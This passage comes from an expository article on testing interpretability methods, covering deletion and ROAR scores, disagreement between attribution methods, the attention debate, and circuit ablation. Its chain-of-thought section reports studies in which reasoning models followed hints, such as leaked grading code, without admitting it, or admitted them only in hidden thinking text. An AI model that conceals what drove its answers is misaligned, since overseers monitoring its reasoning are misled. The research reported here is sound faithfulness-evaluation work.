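If the explanation is just the word "brilliant", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. Over all four steps, the comprehensiveness drops are 0.30, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, which average 0.375. The sufficiency drops are 0, 0, 0.08 and 0.40, which average 0.12. A method that ranked the four words in the opposite order would get 0.12 for comprehensiveness and 0.375 for sufficiency.

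A score of 0.375 is hard to judge without a comparison, so DeYoung and colleagues also ranked words at random. On movie reviews, random rankings scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness, attention weights scored 0.129, and LIME, which fits a small model around a single case, scored 0.187. But attention agreed much better than LIME with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). A tester who checked only whether the explanations looked right would therefore have chosen attention, even though it did worse than LIME on deletion.

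### Text and images that the model has never seen

Deleting a word from a review can leave a phrase like "a truly film", and the model probably saw very little text like that in training. If the probability of its output then falls, the model may have needed the missing word, or it may just handle garbled text badly. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, note that earlier evaluations usually deleted words or replaced them with a fixed value. They argue that a test should use altered inputs that still resemble the model's training data.

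*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this problem for photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average color cut a standard image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53% on the damaged test images. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and nearly all of the first network's drop in accuracy came from how different they were from the images it was trained on.

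Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% with the average color, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each damaged training set, and measure their accuracy on the matching test set.
4. Compare the result with what happens when the ranking is random.

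The better a method is at finding useful pixels, the more accuracy should fall when those pixels are removed. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried any information. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with all the useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy still dropped quickly, which made a completely wrong explanation look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the four useful ones remained.

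They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks on every damaged dataset. Three popular methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than a random ranking at every level of deletion, and no better than an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using the network. All three had looked successful in the version without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, was no better than random either. But squaring the scores before averaging them did far better than random, as did a related method called VarGrad.

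One objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one that the method explained. *GANMEX* (2020) says that ordinary deletion measures one particular model, while ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. If a tester deletes the postcodes from the invented bank example and trains a new model to reproduce the same 1,000 decisions, the new model can use income and still get 900 right. ROAR would then record a loss of only ten percentage points for postcode, the one input that the original model used.

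Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs. They answer that if accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. They also expect redundancy to cause a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of the information is deleted. A large drop is therefore more useful evidence than a small one.

Even a large drop can mislead. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; latest version at an ICML workshop, 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred the attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses no information from the network or the photograph, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, a blurred map can't contain more information about the network than the sharp one. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later variant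 meant to remove distortions of this kind, in 78 of 81.

The shape of the deleted area seems to be the reason. A network retrained on photographs of birds with a random half of the pixels deleted reached 71% accuracy. It reached only 28% when the deleted half was a single random rectangle, because a rectangle can cover a bird's whole head. Neither deletion depended on the network. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-performing methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted scattered pixels. Some of the advantage of those two methods may therefore come from the shape of their maps.

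Song and colleagues still think ROAR is usable if authors report the smoothness of the maps next to the score. Another approach is to test the scoring methods themselves. *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a score designed to handle unfamiliar inputs. To check it, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method, so they knew in advance which versions should score worst. Their score recovered that order better than existing ones did. This check only works if the original explanation contained some accurate information, but it's one of the few ways to get a known right answer in this field.

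### Why scores from two models don't compare

Papers often use AOPC to argue that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that this comparison fails even when the explanations are perfect. Take two tiny models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

Model A = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

Model B = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

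Both models output 1.0, and each input's weight is exactly its contribution, so the list of weights is a perfect explanation of either model. Deleting inputs in order of importance causes drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for model A, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for model B. Comprehensiveness, the average drop, is therefore 0.75 for A and 0.90 for B. Model B scores higher only because it gets most of its output from a single input.

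The comprehensiveness score also depends on how a model combines its inputs. Deleting one of two inputs destroys the result if the model needs both, but if either is enough, the result doesn't change until both are deleted. In two examples built this way, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking could achieve was 0.925 when the model needed both inputs and 0.6 when either was enough.

Real language models differ just as much. On the same set of short reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

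Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The perfect explanations of models A and B now both score 1. Finding the exact limits means trying every possible order of deletion, and a 12-word text has about 479 million. For longer texts, the researchers used a search that keeps just the most promising partial orders at each step. Even so, the search took around ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

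Edin and colleagues tried this on twelve models and eight attribution methods, and compared the rankings before and after using a correlation in which 1 means no change. The ranking of methods within a model hardly changed, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. The ranking of models sometimes changed a lot, with correlations as low as 0.25. So the old scores seem fine for choosing between methods on one model, at least on the tasks tested. They also found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models. They say those conclusions may need to be re-examined, but they didn't rerun the studies to see how many would change.

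Normalization does not address the problem of strange inputs. The "highest" value is the best score that any deletion order can get on the deletion test itself, so a score of 1 means the explanation is perfect only if the test measures the right thing.

### When methods contradict each other

Different attribution methods may give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this problem. One described a refused loan for which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

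Krishna and colleagues used the complaints to define measures of how well two explanations agree. Feature agreement is the fraction of top-ranked inputs that the two explanations share. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position on both lists. If two top-five lists share four inputs but only one is in the same position, feature agreement is 0.8 and rank agreement is 0.2. Other versions check whether the explanations agree on whether an input raised or lowered the output.

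On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words, meaning that they put roughly one word in the same position. On a network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On images, the methods LIME and KernelSHAP shared about 95% of their most important regions, while the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. Most people in a follow-up study had no principled way to choose between explanations that disagreed.

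*Order in the Court* (2021) had already reported disagreement of this kind, and it hasn't gone away. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (ICML 2026) tested methods on models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. The methods often gave contradictory explanations of identical predictions, and often missed DNA patterns that biologists already know about. The paper also criticizes most research in the area for using a single method and reporting only the cases where it worked, so readers never see a disagreement.

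Two methods can disagree even when both work correctly. Suppose a model approves anyone who has either a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. Deleting either one doesn't change the decision, so a method that deletes one input at a time gives both a score of zero. SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs so that their scores add up, gives each of them half. Both results are correct by their methods' definitions, but a user who sees only the two bar charts can't know that the methods measure different things.

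Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are right. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly in Krishna and colleagues' tests on the COMPAS data, but SmoothGrad is an average of gradients. If gradients explain a model poorly, both methods will probably be wrong.

### The argument over attention

The best-known dispute about definitions was over whether attention weights count as a built-in explanation. It concerned older networks, in which a single layer assigned each word a weight.

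In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace expected a faithful explanation to agree with other measures of importance, and they expected that a very different explanation wouldn't fit the same prediction equally well. Attention did badly on both tests. The attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. Jain and Wallace could also shuffle a trained model's attention weights, or search for weights as different as possible from the originals, and often get almost the same prediction.

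Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result and disputed the second. They argued that the model had learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, so substituting weights from outside breaks the link that made attention interesting. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. The average movie review in the data had 179 tokens, which gave them 179 numbers to adjust and only one output to match, so it was unsurprising that they found some.

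Wiegreffe and Pinter ran stricter tests. They first forced a model to weight every word equally. On news articles, it scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. The model barely needed learned attention for this task, so they argued that the data couldn't show whether attention explains its outputs. They then trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while using very different attention. This worked, although the alternatives were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. On movie reviews, one such model scored 0.905 and the original 0.902.

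Finally, they gave the weights to a much simpler model that looks at each word on its own. It scored 0.905 on movie reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words matter for the task. Like ROAR, though, this tests a different model from the one being explained.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what an explanation has to be. They wrote that attention provides *an* explanation, and that Jain and Wallace had shown only that it isn't *the* explanation. If an explanation has to be the only one, which amounts to requiring identifiability, then the imitator models count against attention, as Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded. If it only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter whether other explanations exist, and the way to evaluate it is to ask people,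 which Jain and Wallace hadn't done. The two papers mostly agreed about what happens when someone changes the weights.

Deletion tests were more useful than the argument over the word "explanation". *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who deleted words in order of importance until the model changed its decision. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient ranked the words better than using the weight alone. Other researchers proposed ways to repair attention, and *Order in the Court* notes that some questioned the need for this, since methods designed for attribution already existed.

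Some researchers still argue that attention is "an" explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a legal case, repeats this argument and supports its own attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Testing a model's stated reasoning

A chain of thought doesn't come with a score for each input, so researchers test it by adding something to the input, roughly the reverse of a deletion test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers, say, B. Then they ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

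Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used this design with six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a piece of leaked grading code. The researchers corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both are older reasoning models, which write out a long "thinking" text before they answer.

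This test is better than most because the cause is known, but its result covers only that cause. Even if a model mentions the professor, the rest of its reasoning could still be made up.

The main objection, which Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, is that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of parallel operations, so any short text about it has to leave things out. When they applied other faithfulness tests to the chains of thought that had failed the hint test, some models passed in more than half of the cases. When allowed to generate more text, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint could change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

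This is a good reason not to read 25% as the share of reasoning that is faithful, but it's less reassuring for somebody who relies on the text. If the bank's refusal letter truthfully discussed income and debts but left out the postcode that decided the application, knowing that the letter was merely incomplete wouldn't help the applicant much.

Hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked instead for blatantly illogical steps that models had written in ordinary answers without comment. To test whether a model could recognize these steps as errors, the researchers showed it its own answers in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, flagged an illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one. The researchers take such results to suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors.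 But Claude also flagged a step in 40 of the other 56 answers, so it may just have flagged steps too readily. DeepSeek R1 was more selective, flagging 34 of 170 answers, but people had confirmed only two errors for it to find.

The results depend on which text the researchers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave hints to 12 reasoning models with public weights. In 55.4% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, the model acknowledged it in the thinking text but not in the answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A user who read only the answer would learn about the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the thinking text. Outsiders can't make this comparison for many of the newest commercial models because they can see only a summary of the thinking text.

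The measured rate of faithful reasoning also depends on the grader, which is usually another language model. A 2026 repeat of Anthropic's experiment, run on thirty newer and older models, failed to reproduce the published figures for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3 Opus, a grader from the time of the original study, gave a rate close to the published one on the same transcripts, but a newer Claude model judged far more of the reasoning faithful. Without correct labels, it's impossible to tell which grader was right. All thirty models followed some wrong hints, though less often than correct ones. They also mentioned following a hint more often when it was wrong.

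In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still want people to read chains of thought, which they consider useful for communication and for monitoring models. But they ask researchers to stop treating the text as sufficient for interpretability, to test its faithfulness with the eventual decision in mind, and to report the result next to any claim based on it. Because the grader matters so much, the report should probably name it and include some of the transcripts.

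## How can a claim about a network's internal parts be tested?

Deletion tests and hints change a model's input. When a paper claims that a part of the network does a particular job, researchers can test the claim more directly by changing that part while the model runs. This requires access to the model's weights, so much of this work uses small public models.

### Ablation and activation patching

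Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then transforms the numbers for each token separately. Each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later parts take as input. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit and converts these scores into probabilities.

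Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, a(x) the activation of one part, and s a score for the output. The researcher replaces a(x) with another value, ã, and lets the rest of the network continue:

effect = s(M(x)) − s(M(x) with a(x) replaced by ã)

There are three common choices for ã:

- **Zero ablation** sets it to 0.
- **Mean ablation** uses the part's average activation over a set of reference inputs.
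- **Resample ablation** uses a(x′), the part's activation on a different input x′. This is the same operation as activation patching.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one part. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that part's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part matters for recalling where landmarks are.

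Zero ablation has much the same weakness as deleting words from a sentence, because zero may be far from an activation's usual value. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to normal and remove only the information that differs between the reference inputs.

### The indirect object circuit

The standard example of a circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI.

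Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to giving "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced only the signal that it sends directly to the output, using its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names. A few heads in the last layers had a large effect. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, most of which carry out three steps:

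1. Some heads notice that "John" has already appeared.
2. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. "Name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Ablating all the name mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, which Wang and colleagues called "backup" name movers, compensated. Anyone who ran only this ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Two other heads consistently pushed the model towards the wrong name.

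### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when all heads outside the circuit C are mean-ablated. F(M) is the same average for the full model, v is one head in the circuit, and K is a set of additional heads to ablate.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

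minimality score of v = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the full model. The gap between their logit differences was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's. Later papers often report this percentage as "faithfulness". This measure is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of faithfulness because it only compares outputs, so the bank analyst's income rule would score well on it.

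A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If researchers ablate that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still produces the answer. A complete circuit should perform about as well as the model no matter which of the circuit's components are ablated in both.

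The IOI circuit did well when K was a random set of heads or one whole type of head. Wang and colleagues then added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. They found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the model's whole logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something, and they could not say what most of these sets had in common.

A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested each head v in its circuit by removing a set K of other heads, chosen to make v's contribution visible. All 26 heads passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

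They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the two heads that push towards the wrong name. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, but it was clearly less complete. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it to the full circuit.

The most convincing test may have been the prediction that, if the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. They acknowledged that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

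The explanation covers only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

### How the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with slightly different methods. They list six choices in any ablation experiment, including which parts to replace and what to replace them with. No two of the seven earlier papers they compared used the same combination of choices.

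One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one later part receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
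| Use resampled activations instead of means | Lower |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more reference sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher than for the other order |
| Average the percentages for single sentences | Much higher |

The last row concerns only the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. If we average the logit differences before dividing, the circuit recovers 5/7 of the full model's difference, or 71%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

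When the test used edges and the specified token positions, which fits the original claim best, the median score was well over 100%. This means the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the model did, so it wasn't reproducing the model's behavior very closely. Scores for individual sentences also varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. So despite the 87% average, the circuit and the model behave differently on many sentences.

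Other circuits have scores even further from the ideal. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies how models handle temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 and another with 0.07, where 1 would match the full model. When the researchers included more features in the circuits, the scores slowly approached 1.

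Some choices about how to ablate have a right answer. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges. But they argue that the replacement value partly defines the task. In the IOI experiment, every reference sentence should be followed by a name, so mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next. It therefore tests which heads determine which name the model produces. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the parts that make the model produce a name at all. Neither method is wrong, but they can lead to different circuits.

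A replacement can also add information. In another task, a model had to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resampled activations it was never right, because the replacements always came from an athlete in a different sport. These replacements inserted a wrong answer, so a circuit tested this way can score low even if it contains the right one.

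Percentages from different circuit papers usually can't be compared. A paper should report all six choices and, ideally, the score under several of them.

### Statistical tests of circuits

A score of 87% also doesn't tell us whether 87% is good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests with statistical thresholds:

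- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples.
- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

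They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were in models built to carry out a known program. The other four came from published studies of trained models, and their tasks were IOI, continuing a repeated sequence ("induction"), completing the documentation of a Python function ("docstring"), and naming a year later than a given one ("greater-than").

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
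|---|---|---|---|
| Both artificial circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, although Wang and colleagues had found every head necessary. The two tests measure different things. Wang and colleagues tested heads and could choose which other heads to ablate at the same time to bring out each head's contribution, while Shi and colleagues tested single edges with the rest of the circuit intact. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

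Despite these failures, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% as many edges as the whole model. The strict tests are also hard to pass, since a circuit can fail equivalence by being slightly but consistently worse than the model. But passing equivalence or independence only means that the test found no significant difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often it would miss a real one.

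They also found that knocking out the IOI circuit could do more damage than knocking out the entire model when activations were replaced with resampled ones, but not when they were replaced with zeros. This is a good reason not to accept a large drop in performance as sufficient evidence that a circuit is right.

### Matched controls for attention heads

Many papers ablate an attention head, find that performance on some task drops, and conclude that the head does something important for that task. This is a simpler claim than one about a whole circuit. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined what evidence is needed to support it in GPT-2 small.

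Huang first found a mistake in existing code. GPT-2's attention block combines the outputs of its 12 heads, and the code set a slice of the combined result to zero. This removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's output. On a word-copying task, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057, where 1 is perfect), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. A reviewer who read only the paper's description, "we set the head to zero", could not have noticed the mistake.

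Accuracy was also a poor measure of an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing many answers. On an arithmetic task, the model got 0% right, so its accuracy couldn't fall. Huang therefore measured the log probability the model assigned to the right answer, which can change in both cases.

With these problems fixed, Huang used half of the copying examples to select the five heads with the largest effect and the other half to measure their effects. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for heads drawn at random and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the selected five.

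The heads clearly matter for copying, but they may also matter for other tasks. To check this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The difference was larger for the selected heads than for most random ones, but this could have been chance (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads passed this test. The GPT-2 result shows why a paper that calls something a "copying head" needs a second task for comparison. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the measured damage may come from putting the model in an unnatural state.

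### Where researchers measure a feature

Testing a sparse autoencoder's features involves another hidden choice, which is where in the text to test them. To test whether a feature matters, researchers subtract its contribution from the model's activations and measure how much its next-token predictions change. A feature may be active on hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually pick the one where it is most active.

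Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the token picked for a feature depends on the autoencoder being tested. Noël trained six autoencoders on the same model from the same starting values, changing one training setting each time, so that a given feature should mean the same thing in all six. Any two of them gave the same token for only 13.9% of features on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B.

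If researchers then compare the measured effects, they may think that a feature's importance differs between autoencoders, when they have only measured it at different tokens. These apparent differences accounted for 7.6% of the variation in effects on the first model and 11.9% on the second. When Noël measured all six autoencoders at the same tokens, the shares fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. Another reasonable way of choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% for the second model, so the size of the correction is less certain there.

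More worryingly, 67.4% of the variation came from which token Noël used for a given feature in a given autoencoder. A single number for "the effect of this feature" is therefore not very informative, even in a paper that doesn't compare autoencoders. Of the five published papers Noël looked at that report such effects, four didn't seem to state where the effects were measured, and the fifth used one hand-picked token.

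The experiment used six small autoencoders and features that were active at the same place in all of them. But the basic problem also appears in autoencoders that Google has released, where pairs picked the same token for 30% to 48% of matching features.

The measured effect also depends on the strength of the intervention, because removing a very active feature changes the model's activations more than removing a weak one. In one comparison, a trained autoencoder's rarest features had about 0.7 times the effect of control features from a partly random autoencoder. When Noël divided each effect by the size of the change in activations, the ratio rose to about 1.7, which reversed the conclusion. Papers often don't mention this calculation.

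### Can the better score belong to the worse circuit?

Researchers now often search for circuits with algorithms that typically select for high faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a higher faithfulness score reliably identifies the better of two circuits.

Each comparison was between two circuits of the same size, so neither had an advantage from including more of the model. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. Each circuit was then tested on 100 new prompts by counting how often it gave the same answer as the model (or, for the greater-than task, a correct answer). A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

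Four search algorithms produced circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and three other tasks in pretrained language models. Faithfulness scores computed with resampled activations misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the algorithm. These errors were usually small, since the circuit with the better score agreed with the model only one or two percentage points less often than the other, on average.

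Zero ablation was much worse in a separate experiment, where Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping parts of published ones. On the greater-than task, choosing between circuits by faithfulness gave the worse one in 53.4% of pairs, which is about the same as chance, and these mistakes lost an average of 25.5 percentage points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the ablation itself. It replaces the signals that a circuit's parts receive from the rest of the model, so a circuit may score well because it works well with the replacements rather than because the intact model uses it. To check this, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 of the pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, and the correction also held on new prompts.

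This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so the 96 successes don't measure how often restoring signals would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

Geng and colleagues measured agreement on the new prompts while replacing everything outside the circuit with resampled activations, so this measure depends on ablation too. A circuit can also give the same answers as the model for different reasons. The results show that faithfulness can be a poor guide even to a circuit's answers. They don't directly measure how often selecting a circuit by faithfulness yields the wrong mechanism, except where researchers know the mechanism in advance.

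The published docstring circuit gave the model's answer on only 34% of the new prompts, while the IOI circuit did so on 99%. Circuits that researchers treat as established therefore vary a lot by this measure.

### A neuron that changes its meaning

Before testing what a part does, researchers need a hypothesis. A popular way to get one for a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for something they have in common.

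Interpreting a neuron by the examples that activate it most can mislead, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 using the language model BERT. According to Makelov and colleagues' summary, these examples can suggest conflicting meanings in different datasets because one neuron may respond to several things. Suppose a researcher searches a collection of sports news and finds that a neuron's top ten sentences are all about defeats. Another researcher searches an encyclopedia and finds that the same neuron's top ten are all about acids. Both lists look convincing, and neither researcher has made an error in the analysis. But "this neuron detects defeat" is a claim about the neuron in general, and the evidence covers only the sentences that activate it most in one dataset.

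Repeating the search on a very different dataset is an easy check, but it shows only what activates the neuron. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

### Dormant pathways

Interventions can mislead too. Information in a network is often spread over many neurons, so researchers look for a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of activations, and patch only that. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input x′ into input x gives:

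patched activation = a(x) + [v·a(x′) − v·a(x)] v

Makelov and colleagues show how this can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input. It turns x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and calculates:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The information travels through h₃. The first value, h₁, changes with the input but does not affect the output. The second, h₂, would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

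Patching from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂. Because this has the same effect as replacing h₃, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores its input in h₁ and h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where they trained a direction in one MLP block to change which name the model chose in the IOI task. Patching that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole block didn't reduce it at all. Most directions in the block can't affect anything later, because the block compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that the compression discards, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.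 A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

The result could also explain an earlier finding by other researchers that editing a fact in a language model can work even in a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. If the edit activates a dormant pathway, its success is only weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), developers of the method for finding such directions rejected the word "illusion". They argued that real representations normally include parts that later layers ignore, so good explanations will fail the check too. In the tiny network, they applied the check to h₃, the true pathway. After they removed the part that the output ignores, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

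The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, but that calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter. If we rescale it, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, so the check can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, where a different choice of axes swaps the two directions' roles. They argued that this isn't true of real models, because the new axes would have to mix activations from different components.

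Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as finding nothing. The logit difference can fall by half without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring this difference, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part is important if patching it halves the difference.

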